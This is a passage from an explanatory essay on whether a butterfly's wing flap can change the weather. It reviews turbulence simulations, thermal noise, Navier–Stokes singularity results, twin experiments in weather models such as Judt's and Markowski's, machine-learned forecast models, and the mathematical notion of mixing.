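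Two kinds of noise, distributed differently among the shells, gave the same range of outcomes. The researchers roughly estimate that noise only has to be stronger than about e^(−√Re) to have this effect, where Re is the Reynolds number. For air near the ground, that threshold has thousands of zeros after the decimal point, so thermal noise far exceeds it.

They also timed how long each size of eddy takes to become random, counting it as random once the variation between runs was half its saturation value. For eddies larger than about 10 cm, the time was

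t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

With ε = 0.04, the formula gives about 2 seconds for eddies of 10 cm, 10 seconds for a meter and 17 minutes for a kilometer. The last figure is close to Lilly's 13 minutes, which came from only a rule of thumb. The formula does not include the strength of the noise.

We can't extend the formula to whole weather systems. For one 1,000 km across, it gives about 28 hours, and forecasters routinely predict such systems further ahead than that. Weather is confined to a layer roughly 10 km deep, so a large storm system is nearly flat and does not behave like a three-dimensional eddy. The figures are for turbulence in the lowest kilometer or so of air.

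At smaller sizes, the model also leaves out clouds, the Earth's rotation and layers of warm and cold air. It doesn't represent location either, since each number stands for all the eddies of one size, wherever they are. Large eddies therefore can't carry small ones along, as they do in real air, and a disturbance can't begin in Brazil and spread to Texas. Bandak and colleagues also started from states that were already rough at all sizes, because from a smooth start they would have had to wait for the roughness to develop.

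Thermal noise disturbs every part of the air all the time, whereas a butterfly's flap disturbs one place once and may fade before anything amplifies it. The result therefore makes it plausible that tiny disturbances in general can randomize the air on the scale of a kilometer, but not that any particular one will.

### Near-repeats in a wind tunnel

This is hard to test in a real flow because nobody can restart turbulence from almost the same state. Lorenz suggested looking instead for *analogues*, moments when a flow happens to return close to an earlier state. He tried this with weather maps in 1969 but had too few observations to find many close matches.

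In *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026) applied the idea to data from a wind tunnel at Modane in France, where a probe had recorded the air speed at one point 25,000 times a second for 1,000 seconds. They took short sequences of three readings, found the 50 closest matches to each in another part of the record, and measured how quickly each sequence and its matches diverged. The gap grew exponentially at first, then more slowly as a power of time, and finally levelled off. After a long enough delay, its size no longer depended on how close the match had been.

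The theory predicts these stages. It also predicts that growth in the middle stage should not depend on the quality of the match, but in the experiment it did. Granero Belinchon and colleagues attribute this to rare, violent events, which are overrepresented among the poor matches. A more basic limitation is that the three readings came from one point, so two moments can match closely there while the flow in the rest of the tunnel is completely different. The researchers saw the same stages with sequences of 10 and 15 readings, but these also came from a single point. The experiment is better evidence for how errors grow than for a ceiling on prediction time that holds however small the first error is.

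### What is proved about the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a viscous fluid, treated as a continuous substance. Weather models solve approximations of them. In 2024 Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the ceiling on prediction was a rigorous property of these equations. He connected this question with the unsolved problem of whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize in 2000.

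The answer is no. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presents a proof, found by an AI system and verified by the proof checker Lean, that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and becomes longer and thinner. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news three days later in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026). In November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that such breakdowns also occur without any outside force in both the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations.

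None of this proves Lorenz's claim. A fixed limit on forecasting depends on how quickly two neighboring flows separate, which the breakdown of a single flow doesn't establish. While a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations remains smooth, it depends continuously on its starting state, so a small enough first error keeps the forecast accurate up to any chosen time in that period. The proof also concerns a carefully constructed vortex, and ordinary turbulence may never behave this way. Real air can't move infinitely fast, because it consists of molecules and the equations stop describing it before that point.

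A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that an answer either way would not radically change how people model the weather, because they already understand well what their simulations can and can't do.

Mathematicians have proved that the Euler equations can have many solutions from one rough starting flow. They have also proved spontaneous stochasticity for specks of dust carried by a simplified model of a turbulent wind, and for the flow itself in some toy models. For the Navier–Stokes equations it is still a conjecture, and Bandak and colleagues regard it as an open question. A proof would have to show that, as viscosity and noise both shrink towards zero, runs from the same starting state keep spreading over a fixed range of outcomes in a fixed time. To test it under the conditions of the air near the ground, simulations that include thermal noise would have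 to reach Reynolds numbers several hundred thousand times higher than they do now.

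## Can a disturbance as small as a wing flap survive friction in the air?

A wing flap moves a little air once, in one place, and friction starts to slow that air immediately. Roger Pielke Sr. based his "categorical NO" on this friction. In *Can a Butterfly in Brazil Really Cause a Tornado in Texas?* (2024), Pielke, Bo-Wen Shen and Xubin Zeng, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Arizona, argued that a disturbance can grow or travel far only if it gains kinetic energy faster than viscosity turns it into heat. By their figures, viscosity dominates at sizes of about 0.1 to 10 millimeters. A flap moves air over a distance close to 10 millimeters, so they concluded that its energy would turn into heat almost at once.

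Pielke and his coauthors accept that a thunderstorm in Brazil can affect distant weather, and they leave open how large a disturbance must be to do this. Their objection is therefore more about size than distance. If a flap could change a Brazilian thunderstorm, they would have little reason to deny that it could change the weather elsewhere.

Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) repeated their conclusion in *Butterfly effects*, a letter to *Physics Today*, calling the effect of a flap "not at all plausible for the real atmosphere". Palmer (2024) replied under the same title that their model was plausible but heuristic, and that nobody had rigorously proved or disproved the real butterfly effect. He also cited work by Bandak and colleagues as a sign that large circulations may be sensitive even to the motions of single molecules. That work concerns constant noise, so it doesn't directly address an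 argument about one brief flap.

### Friction against stirring

We can check Pielke's argument with rough arithmetic. Friction stops a swirl of size ℓ in a time of about ℓ²/ν, where ν is the viscosity, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ m²/s for air. For a swirl of 10 millimeters, this is about seven seconds. The surrounding eddies stretch and fold the swirl in about one turnover time, which at this size is about 0.14 seconds, using Bandak and colleagues' values for air near the ground. This is some 50 times faster than friction would stop it. The difference shrinks at smaller sizes, and the two times are equal at about half a millimeter, the dissipative scale.

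Near the ground, a flap is about 20 times larger than the dissipative scale. Pielke's upper limit of 10 millimeters fits much calmer air, because the dissipative scale grows as the flow of energy ε falls, in proportion to ε^(−1/4). In air where ε is 10,000 times smaller, the scale is about 5 millimeters. Some flaps also disturb much more than a centimeter of air, since a monarch's wings span about 10 centimeters.

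Pielke is still right that the flap's own energy does not survive. It passes down to smaller eddies and becomes heat within seconds. But that does not prove that the air ends up in the state it would have been in without the flap.

### Three effects with one name

Some of the disagreement is about what "butterfly effect" means. Shen, Pielke, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects within Lorenz Models*, separate three ideas and trace each to a different work by Lorenz:

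- Sensitive dependence comes from the 1963 paper, and they regard it as well accepted.
- The idea that a tiny disturbance can create an organized circulation far away, such as a tornado, comes from the 1972 talk, and they think it best to treat it as a metaphor.
- The idea that small-scale motions together limit how far ahead anyone can forecast comes from the 1969 paper, and they describe work on it as ongoing.

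Palmer's "real butterfly effect" is the limit on forecasting, while Pielke's "NO" is about the distant tornado. Someone could consistently accept both.

Shen and colleagues argue that a flap could create a tornado only if some of its energy passed to larger motions and crossed vast distances "while still retaining coherent information content". They also point out that neither of Lorenz's models can test this. The 1963 model does not include motions across a range of sizes, and the 1969 model treats the air as statistically the same everywhere, so it cannot represent a butterfly or a tornado at a particular location.

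Their requirement is stricter than Lorenz's question demands. He asked whether two weather situations that differ by one butterfly come to differ by a tornado. The difference between the two situations can take its energy from the surrounding flow, so the flap needn't supply the tornado's energy. Nor does it need to send a recognizable signal to Texas. In a 2008 lecture that Shen and colleagues quote, Lorenz said of his question that "even today I am unsure of the proper answer".

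### Disturbing one spot in a turbulent flow

*Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence* (Valadão, Cencini and colleagues, 2026) follows a small, local disturbance through turbulence in a simplified model of the atmosphere. Few researchers had previously followed such a disturbance through a turbulent flow. The surface quasi-geostrophic model describes a rapidly rotating, layered fluid by the buoyancy at its surface, which plays much the same role as temperature. The model is two-dimensional, but energy passes from large eddies to small ones much as Kolmogorov described for three dimensions.

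The researchers used a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 points and three Reynolds numbers between about 16,000 and 25,000. They ran each flow twice with the same random stirring, adding a small disturbance at one spot in the second run. Its energy was about a ten-billionth of the energy of the flow. They then tracked the energy of the difference between the runs, E, which changes at the rate

dE/dt = P − D

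D is the rate at which friction removes energy from the difference. (The model's weak drag on the largest motions removes a little more.) P is the rate at which the difference gains energy from the flow, which happens when the disturbed wind carries warm or cold fluid to places the undisturbed wind would not have.

For the first test, the researchers divided the flow into nine squares. In each square they disturbed the point with the strongest buoyancy, at the center of a vortex, and the point with the weakest, between vortices. In all 18 cases the difference from the undisturbed flow first lost energy, then recovered, and then grew exponentially, as in ordinary chaos. Disturbances outside vortices usually recovered quickly and spread widely, while most of those inside stayed small and confined for much longer.

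A vortex protects the flow from a disturbance because of its shape. In a round vortex, buoyancy changes with distance from the center, but the disturbed wind blows in circles around the center. The wind moves fluid between places with the same buoyancy, so P stays close to zero and does little to offset friction. This protection lasts only as long as the vortex. In two of the 18 runs the vortex soon broke up, so where a disturbance started was not enough to predict how long it would take to recover.

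Valadão and colleagues then repeated the experiment at about 190 to 375 random positions for each size of disturbance. They measured the *return time*, the time the difference took to regain its initial energy. It ranged from a small fraction of a Lyapunov time to several Lyapunov times, and smaller disturbances took longer on average. If σ is the width of the disturbance and ℓ_ν is the dissipative scale, the average return time in Lyapunov times was about

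4.78 − 1.81 ln(σ/ℓ_ν)

A disturbance as wide as the dissipative scale therefore took almost five Lyapunov times to recover, and each halving of the width added about 1.25 more. Disturbances at least ten times as wide as the dissipative scale hardly shrank.

If this rule held for real air, friction would barely delay the growth of a centimeter-wide disturbance near the ground. In the much calmer air with a dissipative scale of 5 millimeters, the same disturbance would shrink at first but recover within minutes. These estimates are rough because real air is three-dimensional, but they are hard to reconcile with Pielke's claim that a flap cannot matter "under any circumstances".

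### Why a difference can shrink before it grows

A disturbance can shrink at first even in a chaotic system, as it can in Lorenz's equations, because some parts of it fade while another part grows. The disturbance grows at the full rate only once the fastest-growing pattern makes up most of what is left. Physicists describe this as the disturbance aligning with the direction of fastest growth.

Suppose a disturbance has size 1, almost all of it in a pattern that friction shrinks at a rate of 4 per second. Only a thousandth of it is in a pattern that grows at a rate of 1 per second. After t seconds its size is

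e^(−4t) + 0.001 e^t

The total falls below 0.01 in less than two seconds. By then, most of what remains is in the growing pattern. After about seven seconds, the total has returned to 1. Someone who watched only the first second would conclude that the disturbance was dying out.

A small spot of disturbed fluid behaves similarly because it is a sum of waves of many lengths. Friction damps a wave at a rate proportional to 1/length², so it quickly removes the short waves, which contain most of the energy. The weak long waves survive and grow. In the surface quasi-geostrophic model, the fastest-growing waves are about ten times as long as the dissipative scale, with length defined as the inverse of the wavenumber, so a disturbance already that wide hardly weakens. A narrower one starts with less energy in the growing waves and takes longer to regain the energy it loses.

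By the time the disturbances had grown to four times their initial energy, they all had the same mixture of wavelengths, regardless of how wide they had been at the start. A butterfly and a closing door could still lead to different weather, but nobody could tell from the wavelengths of the resulting disturbance which one had caused it.

Shen and colleagues also discuss the proverb in which a lost horseshoe nail leads, step by step, to the loss of a kingdom. The proverb suggests that a small disturbance grows steadily and that later events never reverse the result. Lorenz said in 2008 that it described simple instability better than true chaos, in which differences grow at some times and shrink at others.

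### Sinking into thermal noise

The simulations of single spots leave out thermal noise. Valadão and colleagues included it in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, using the same kind of shell model as Bandak and colleagues. A shell model has no locations, so they disturbed only eddies of one size, about half the dissipative scale, and compared the disturbed and undisturbed flows in 1,000 runs. They averaged the logarithm of the difference between the flows because a few fast-growing runs would have dominated an ordinary average.

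Without noise, the difference shrank, reached a minimum after about 8.5 turnover times of the smallest eddies, and then grew exponentially. In air near the ground, 8.5 turnovers would take about a sixth of a second. The time to the minimum was almost the same for eddies of different sizes, but how far the difference shrank varied. Disturbances far below the dissipative scale shrank by several orders of magnitude and took much longer to recover.

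The researchers then added thermal noise, giving the two runs in each pair different random fluctuations. The difference between the runs shrank only until it reached the level of the noise, then grew just as it did in pairs that started from identical states and differed only in their noise. When the noise was weaker, the difference shrank further before it started to grow.

Other work suggests that real air has such a floor. *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise* (2021) predicts that, near the ground, molecular motion begins to dominate at sizes slightly below the dissipative scale. *Thermal noise competes with turbulent fluctuations below millimeter scales* (2021) reports that this motion matters at sizes from a fraction of a millimeter down to the distance a molecule travels between collisions. According to *Thermal Fluctuations in the Dissipation Range of Homogeneous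 Isotropic Turbulence* (2021), the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations need an added noise term at these sizes.

Valadão and colleagues conclude that the literal butterfly effect is "theoretically possible", but that friction may make a disturbance indistinguishable from thermal noise. They also write that the noise keeps disturbances from vanishing, which is misleading. Once the difference between their two runs had shrunk to the level of the noise, it grew because the runs had different noise, and it would have grown the same way without any disturbance.

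To isolate the effect of the disturbance, we must use the same noise in both runs. The noise terms then cancel when we subtract one run from the other, and the difference obeys the same kind of equation as in the runs without noise. The difference should keep shrinking past the floor, reach its minimum and grow again. This doesn't settle which of the two comparisons matters for causation.

The disturbances in the shell model were also much smaller than a flap. They were half the dissipative scale, or about a quarter of a millimeter near the ground, and a flap of 10 millimeters is roughly 40 times larger. The experiment shows what would happen to a disturbance far smaller than a butterfly's, or to a butterfly-sized one in much calmer air.

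### Vanishing or getting lost

The dispute over friction confuses two claims. One is that the difference made by a flap vanishes, so the later weather is the same as it would have been without the flap. The other is that nobody could detect that difference among all the others or trace a tornado back to it. Pielke's conclusion requires the difference to vanish, but most of the evidence supports only the claim that nobody could detect or trace it.

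In both models, friction shrank the difference, but it grew back whenever the two runs were otherwise the same. There is also a more general reason to doubt that the difference would vanish. Friction turns the flap's energy into heat, which is the motion of molecules, so the molecules move differently than they would have without the flap. In classical mechanics, two different states never merge into one. Collisions between molecules also magnify such differences extremely quickly, as Palmer's calculation about the butterfly in Andromeda illustrated.

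This makes Palmer's appeal to single molecules more relevant than it first seemed. Even if friction erased the flap's effect on the wind, the air's thermal noise would still be slightly different. If Bandak and colleagues are right that such a difference changes the large eddies, the flap could still affect them through the molecules. But this argument depends on their result holding for real air, and they showed it only in a shell model.

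The claim that the difference becomes untraceable is much safer. The flap is one disturbance among countless others, it soon loses its original form, and if it is slight enough it becomes weaker than the thermal noise. No instrument could detect it after that. Forecasters can therefore ignore individual butterflies, whether or not they change the weather.

Nobody has followed a disturbance from the size of a flap to the size of a storm. Valadão and colleagues stopped their simulations of disturbances at single spots while the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed flows was still tiny, before it could spread to larger eddies and stop growing. Friction in their model also represents all the motions too small for the grid, so it dissipates motion at a different scale from the half-millimeter scale in real air. They add that the duration of the early decay depends on how the difference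 is measured, and energy is only one possible measure.

Testing directly whether a flap's disturbance survives would require an enormous simulation. Dividing a single cubic kilometer of air into boxes half a millimeter wide would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ boxes, compared with 67 million points in the surface quasi-geostrophic simulations. Pielke and his coauthors point out that no existing weather model can represent anything as small as a flap.

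### Calm air and the equator

In 1972, Lorenz also had doubts unrelated to friction. A butterfly's influence begins in a small volume of air, and some of the numerical methods suited to studying how errors grow were not suited to studying how they spread. Lorenz mentioned an unconfirmed hypothesis that the influence would spread in turbulent air but not in calm air.

Simulations of three-dimensional turbulence give this some support. A conference abstract, *Characteristics of significant and insignificant regions in isotropic turbulence*, describes about a million runs, each with a disturbance in a different place. Disturbances grew most in regions with intense motion, strong rotation and rapid loss of energy to friction, and least in quiet regions. Encinar and Jiménez (2023) found in *Identifying causal significance in three-dimensional isotropic turbulence* that the size of the disturbance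 also matters. For disturbances about as large as the largest eddies, growth depended mainly on the region's kinetic energy.

The regions of strong rotation are puzzling, because vortices in the surface quasi-geostrophic model protected the flow from disturbances. The results may differ because the vortices in that model are large and long-lived, whereas strong rotation in three-dimensional turbulence usually occurs near violent stretching. If so, vortices in a gusty field may protect the flow from a butterfly's disturbance less than the two-dimensional results suggest.

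Air also rarely stays calm for long. A disturbance that hardly grows overnight may still be there when the sun heats the ground the next morning and makes the air turbulent. The million runs can't show how much of it would be left, because their flow was turbulent throughout, even in its quiet regions.

Lorenz's remaining doubt was whether an error could cross the equator, which separates most of Brazil from Texas. He thought the tropical atmosphere was so unlike the air at higher latitudes that it was "almost as if" it were "a different fluid". An error might spread for thousands of miles within one hemisphere and never reach the other. None of these turbulence simulations includes an equator, so testing this doubt requires a model of the whole atmosphere.

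## What happens when a weather model is run twice with a tiny difference?

Meteorologists now routinely run weather models twice, as Lorenz described in 1972. In a *twin experiment*, they simulate some days or weeks of weather, run the model again from almost the same starting state, and record how the two runs diverge. The equations, grid and computer code stay the same. The first run doesn't have to match the real weather, because researchers compare the two runs only with each other.

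To measure the gap at one place, they can combine the differences in wind and temperature into a *difference total energy*:

DTE = ½ (Δu² + Δv² + (c/T₀) ΔT²)

Δu and Δv are the differences in the eastward and northward winds, and ΔT is the difference in temperature. The heat capacity of air, c, and a reference temperature, T₀, convert the last term to the same units as the others. The average squared difference between two unrelated states is twice the normal variance of the weather, so researchers count the runs as saturated when the difference between them reaches that level. They can also separate the difference into waves of various lengths to see whether the runs differ in single clouds or whole storm systems.

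### Twenty days on a 4-kilometer mesh

Global weather models long used grid cells more than 10 km wide. Cells that size are too coarse to simulate individual storm clouds, so the models estimated the clouds' overall effect with simplified formulas. *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations* (Judt, 2018) used cells about 4 km wide, small enough to simulate most deep storm clouds directly. The model had almost 37 million cells in each of 55 layers.

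Judt started the model from the real weather of October 19, 2012, and ran it for a day to let fine detail develop. He then made three perturbed runs, starting on October 20, 25 and 30, by adding random noise to the temperature everywhere. The noise was typically 0.01°C, much smaller than any error in real observations. Judt compared it to the effect of butterflies, but it involves far more energy than a wing flap. Warming an average grid cell by 0.01°C takes about 25 billion joules, while a flap takes a small fraction of one joule.

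In the first 12 hours, the runs diverged mainly in the belt of thunderstorms near the equator and along weather fronts. The difference energy at first doubled in less than an hour. Its growth then slowed, but it still increased at least a thousandfold in the first two days. After that it doubled roughly every 39 hours until about day 13, and it saturated on day 17. Only one pair of runs lasted long enough to saturate, so Judt prefers to put the limit of predictability at around two to three weeks.

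Judt thinks this confirms Lorenz's idea that there is a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast. When differences double in under an hour, halving the initial error extends the forecast by less than an hour. He estimates that a nearly perfect description of all the smaller motions would extend a forecast by at most two days, compared with knowing only the large weather systems.

However, Judt tried only one strength of noise. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared perturbations of several sizes in two other physics-based models. The smallest grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so each further reduction in size added less predictable time. This pattern is expected if predictability has a time limit, although no model with a finite grid can show that the limit holds for errors of every size. In Judt's runs, the difference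 grew at all scales at once, rather than climbing from small eddies to large ones as in the simple picture.

These runs can't settle Lorenz's doubt about whether a disturbance could cross the equator, because the noise was everywhere from the start. But they support his view that the tropics behave differently. The two runs stayed most alike there, and *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions*, a 2020 analysis of the same simulations, concluded that tropical weather stays predictable for longer.

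### From a cloud to a weather system

In physics-based models, a weak perturbation appears to grow in several stages, which *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) summarizes.

The difference between the two runs starts to grow in convection. When moist air rises, its water vapor condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise faster. If the air is a hundredth of a degree warmer in one run, a cloud may form a few minutes earlier or a few kilometers away. The two runs then release large amounts of heat in different places.

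This heating pushes on the surrounding air and sets off gravity waves, in which air bobs up and down like water around a dropped stone, and these waves carry the difference away from the clouds. In an animation of Judt's runs, the difference appears to radiate from the storms, and he suggests gravity waves may be responsible.

Some of the change remains after the waves have passed. Where the heating has altered the air pressure, air starts to flow from high pressure to low, but the Earth's rotation deflects it until it circles the region instead. This process, called geostrophic adjustment, turns a short burst of heating into a broad swirl that lasts much longer than the cloud.

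In the middle latitudes, large weather systems then amplify the difference. These systems draw their energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles, and one that starts slightly differently develops differently. This accounts for the steady doubling between the second day and the thirteenth. The tropics lack this source of growth, and Judt does not know what makes differences there spread beyond clusters of storms. The influence of a butterfly in Brazil would have to spread through that unknown process or reach higher latitudes first.

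Global averages also don't show what happens to a particular storm. After seven and a half days, Typhoon Son-Tinh had nearly the same position and shape in two of Judt's runs, although most motions smaller than a large weather system already differed almost completely between the runs by day five. So a large overall difference between two runs doesn't show that a given storm in one would be missing from the other.

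### Twenty-five tornado storms

Judt's grid cells are much larger than a tornado. *What is the Intrinsic Predictability of Tornadic Supercell Thunderstorms?* (Markowski, 2020) simulated 25 supercells using grid points only 75 meters apart, in an area about 128 km across. Supercells are long-lived thunderstorms with a rotating updraft, and they produce most of the strongest tornadoes.

Markowski added random temperature changes of up to 0.25°C to the lowest kilometer of air. He did this five times with different random numbers and let each version develop for 12 hours, until the air was fully turbulent. The five versions had the same average temperature, humidity and wind at each height, but their gusts and eddies were in different places. He then started a storm in each version by inserting a large bubble of warm, moist air, and repeated this with the bubble moved 2 km north, south, east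 and west, which gave 25 storms.

The simulations used conditions extremely favorable for tornadoes, and every storm produced at least a weak one. But the tornadoes' strongest winds ranged from about 30 to over 60 meters per second, or from EF0 to EF3 on the scale meteorologists use to rate tornado damage. The tornadoes also formed at different times and lasted for different lengths of time. The storms' paths were much more alike. Two hours after the storms began, all the tornado tracks lay within a band 15 km wide.

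Markowski could not find out why some tornadoes were stronger. He compared the nine storms that produced strong tornadoes with the nine that produced the weakest, looking at how cold the air flowing out of each storm was, how strong its updraft was and how much it rotated near the ground. On average, the weaker group had slightly stronger updrafts and more rotation, though neither difference was statistically significant. One storm looked unremarkable five minutes before it produced a tornado with winds of 56 meters per second. Markowski remarked that one might just as well blame a butterfly.

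How we describe the tornado partly determines whether it depended on the random numbers. Every run produced a tornado within two hours, but only nine produced a strong one, rated EF2 or higher. A tornado at a particular farm at a particular minute would have been rarer still.

Under less favorable conditions, it may be uncertain whether a tornado forms at all. Markowski describes an experiment in which Coffer and colleagues started with measurements taken near supercells that had not produced tornadoes and varied the wind at random by 2 meters per second. Six of their 15 simulated storms produced weak tornadoes. Yokota and colleagues simulated a Japanese storm that had produced a strong tornado, and only seven of their 33 runs contained one. However, both groups used changes about as large as ordinary forecasting errors, so their results are limited evidence about the effects of tiny ones.

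Markowski's random changes were also far larger than a flap, but when he made them five times weaker, the air was just as turbulent after 12 hours. The storms differed because the eddies were arranged differently, and a much weaker disturbance might rearrange them too. By the formula that Bandak and colleagues found in their shell model, thermal noise randomizes kilometer-wide eddies in about 17 minutes. If real air behaves similarly, a butterfly flapping that morning in the air that later fed the storm could have changed the tornado. The case for that butterfly is stronger than for one in Brazil, because its influence would have much less distance to travel.

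### Numerical noise that outruns sound

If we disturb a model's air at one spot in Brazil to test whether a butterfly there could affect the weather in Texas, the model's Texas weather might change much too soon. Sound needs about six hours to travel the roughly 7,500 km from central Brazil to Texas, and winds are far slower. But Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found in *Seeding Chaos* that any difference between two runs of the widely used Weather Research and Forecasting Model spreads at many times the speed of sound.

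They think this happens because the model updates the value at each grid point using the values at several points on either side, so a difference at one point affects fairly distant points after a single time step. If the points are 4 km apart, the calculation reaches three points away and each step covers 20 seconds, the difference can travel 12 km in 20 seconds, or 600 meters per second, almost twice the speed of sound. A model that repeats the calculation several times per step spreads the difference even faster.

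At first the resulting errors are only about a millionth of a degree. Ancell (2017), in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, judged them probably harmless where dry air dominates. In moist air they can grow rapidly, and within a day one run may have an area of heavy rain or a rotating supercell that the other lacks. Ancell and colleagues tried filtering and smoothing the model's output as it ran, but could not prevent the problem. A researcher who disturbed the air in Brazil and got a different storm in Texas a day later could therefore easily mistake a numerical error for a physical influence.

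Judt's and Markowski's results are less vulnerable to this noise, because both researchers changed the air throughout the area they were studying, leaving nowhere unchanged for it to spread. The noise also doesn't cast doubt on the growth of the difference, because once two runs differ by a millionth of a degree in moist air, the simulated clouds amplify that difference wherever it came from. But the noise does make twin experiments unreliable evidence about how a local disturbance travels, which was one of Lorenz's original worries.

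### Why forecasters can ignore butterflies

Errors in larger motions can also spoil a forecast. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, used an improved version of Lorenz's 1969 model to repeat one of his experiments that later researchers had mostly overlooked. Lorenz had put a small error into the model's smallest motions in one run, and an error with the same energy into its largest motions in another. The forecasts failed about equally fast. An error in large motions quickly spreads to small ones and grows until the error there is as large as it can get. It then spreads back to larger motions much as if it had started in the small ones.

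Since large motions contain much more energy, an error with the same energy is a far smaller fraction of the total. In the model, the energy at each wavelength is proportional to the wavelength to the power 5/3. An error of 100% at 10 km is therefore equivalent at 400 km to an error of

(10/400)^(5/3) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2%. Durran and Gingrich also imagined butterflies all over the world flapping together, so that forecasters knew nothing about motions 10 cm long. By the same formula, an error of a billionth of one percent at 400 km would do as much damage, although they acknowledge that this stretches the model far beyond its valid range.

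They then removed some of the errors from the start of a simulated forecast. Removing all errors smaller than 400 km made practically no difference to the forecast from the sixth hour onward. When they instead removed the errors larger than 400 km, errors in motions about 100 km long took roughly three times as long to reach the same size.

The model is very simple and doesn't describe storm clouds properly. But Durran and Weyn (2016) reached a similar conclusion with a much more complete cloud model in *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies*. For forecasts more than three or four hours ahead, they found that reducing errors at scales of around 100 km was likely to help more than reducing errors at much smaller scales. Sun and Zhang (2016), in *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability*, agree that large-scale errors control the accuracy of most current forecasts, but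 say the butterfly effect also matters in practice where moist convection is strong, especially for smaller weather systems.

All this concerns practical forecasting, not whether a flap can change the weather. A forecast starts with errors in the large-scale winds that are far bigger than anything a butterfly could cause. But when we ask what one flap changed, we compare two atmospheres whose large-scale winds were identical, so those errors don't affect the comparison. Durran makes a similar distinction in the University of Washington's *For weather forecasting, precise observations matter more than butterflies* (2016). He calls the butterfly effect important as an example of how errors might theoretically spread, but says that "actual butterflies don't matter for forecasts".

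### Good forecasts, wrong differences

Some of the best forecasts now come from machine-learned models, which learn how the atmosphere changes from decades of past weather. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, found that one of them "completely fails" to reproduce the fast early growth of tiny perturbations. They tested several more in *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2026). Some showed no fast early growth, and others showed it only because of numerical noise. Chen and colleagues examined four probabilistic models, which produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, differences spread to larger scales over time, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the failure to training data that leave out small,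 fast motions. When they ran a version of the model Pangu-Weather that advances one hour at a time instead of 24, tiny perturbations did grow quickly, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. The usual models are still chaotic, but they amplify small differences at the same moderate rate regardless of their size.

A model can therefore forecast the weather well and still be wrong about what a tiny change would do. Someone who ran such a model with and without a wing flap might find the two runs still almost identical after two weeks, and wrongly conclude that the flap made no difference. Forecast scores would not reveal the mistake, because forecasts can be checked only against the weather that occurred. Nobody can directly check a physics-based model's answer either, but physicists have tested the laws behind its equations in many other settings.

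## Does the flap change the probability of a tornado?

Comparing two runs of a weather model shows how a small change affects one stretch of weather. It does not show whether such changes make tornadoes more common, because a small change may add a tornado in one pair of runs and remove one in the next. Lorenz proposed in 1972 that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, but he gave no derivation. For many chaotic systems, the result follows from a property called mixing.

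### Trajectories separate, probabilities converge

A system is *mixing* if any region of starting states eventually spreads over phase space, so that knowing about an early event is no help in predicting a late one. In symbols, for any region A of starting states and any region B of later states,

lim(t → ∞) P(B at time t | A at time 0) = P(B)

The left side is the chance that a system starting somewhere in A will be in B at time t. The right side is the fraction of time the system spends in B over the long run. If B contains all the states with a tornado in a certain part of Texas, P(B) is the ordinary frequency of tornadoes there. The formula applies only to regions, because in a deterministic system a single exact starting state gives B a probability of 0 or 1, however long we wait.

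The name comes from stirring. Stirring stretches a drop of ink in a glass of water into thinner and thinner threads, until every spoonful contains about the same amount of ink, no matter where the drop went in.

In the doubling map, the same stretching that separates nearby trajectories (sensitive dependence) also makes probability distributions converge (mixing). If we take all the numbers in an interval 1/1,024 wide and double them ten times, dropping the whole-number part each time, the interval doubles in width at every step and ends up covering the range from 0 to 1 evenly. Two numbers that started close together may now be far apart, but the group as a whole is spread out exactly as it would have been if we had started with any other interval of that width.

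Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argued that chaos can be defined as mixing. On this view, chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way other systems are not, because everything that happened long enough ago is approximately irrelevant to the probability of any event now. Park notes that other philosophers, including Gordon Belot and John Earman, regard mixing as necessary for chaos but not sufficient.

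Luzzatto, Melbourne and Paccaut proved in *The Lorenz attractor is mixing* that Lorenz's three equations have this property. Stretching alone was not enough for the proof, because if every trip around the attractor took the same time, trajectories that set out together would keep coming back in step, and the starting time would never stop mattering. This doesn't happen because trajectories slow down as they pass the state of rest. The closer they pass, the longer they take, without any upper limit, so they can't all keep returning in step. Araújo and Melbourne (2015) later proved in *Exponential decay of correlations for nonuniformly hyperbolic flows* that the probabilities converge exponentially fast.

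Nobody has proved that the atmosphere is mixing, and Park assumes only that the weather behaves approximately this way. The atmosphere also has seasons and a changing climate, so its long-run frequencies are not constant. Park therefore uses the frequency of tornadoes for the time in question.

### A storm in three binary digits

Whether a tornado occurs can depend on a flap even if the flap doesn't change the tornado's probability. For example, suppose the starting number for the doubling map is chosen at random, with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely, and a storm occurs at the 30th step if binary digits 31, 32 and 33 of the starting number are all 1. After 30 doublings, these are the first three digits, so a storm occurs if the number is then at least 7/8.

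Suppose the flap adds 2⁻³¹ to the starting number. This always changes binary digit 31. It may also carry into earlier digits, as adding 1 to 19 does in decimal, but it never changes digits 32 and 33.

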